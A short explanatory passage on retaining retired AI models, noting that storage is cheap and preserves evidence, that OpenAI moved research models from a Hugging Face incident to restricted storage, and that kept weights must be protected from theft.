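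Storing a retired model probably costs little compared with training a new one, and it preserves evidence. OpenAI moved the research models involved in the Hugging Face incident to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. But a company that keeps a retired model has to protect the weights for as long as they exist, because anyone who stole them could run the model again.
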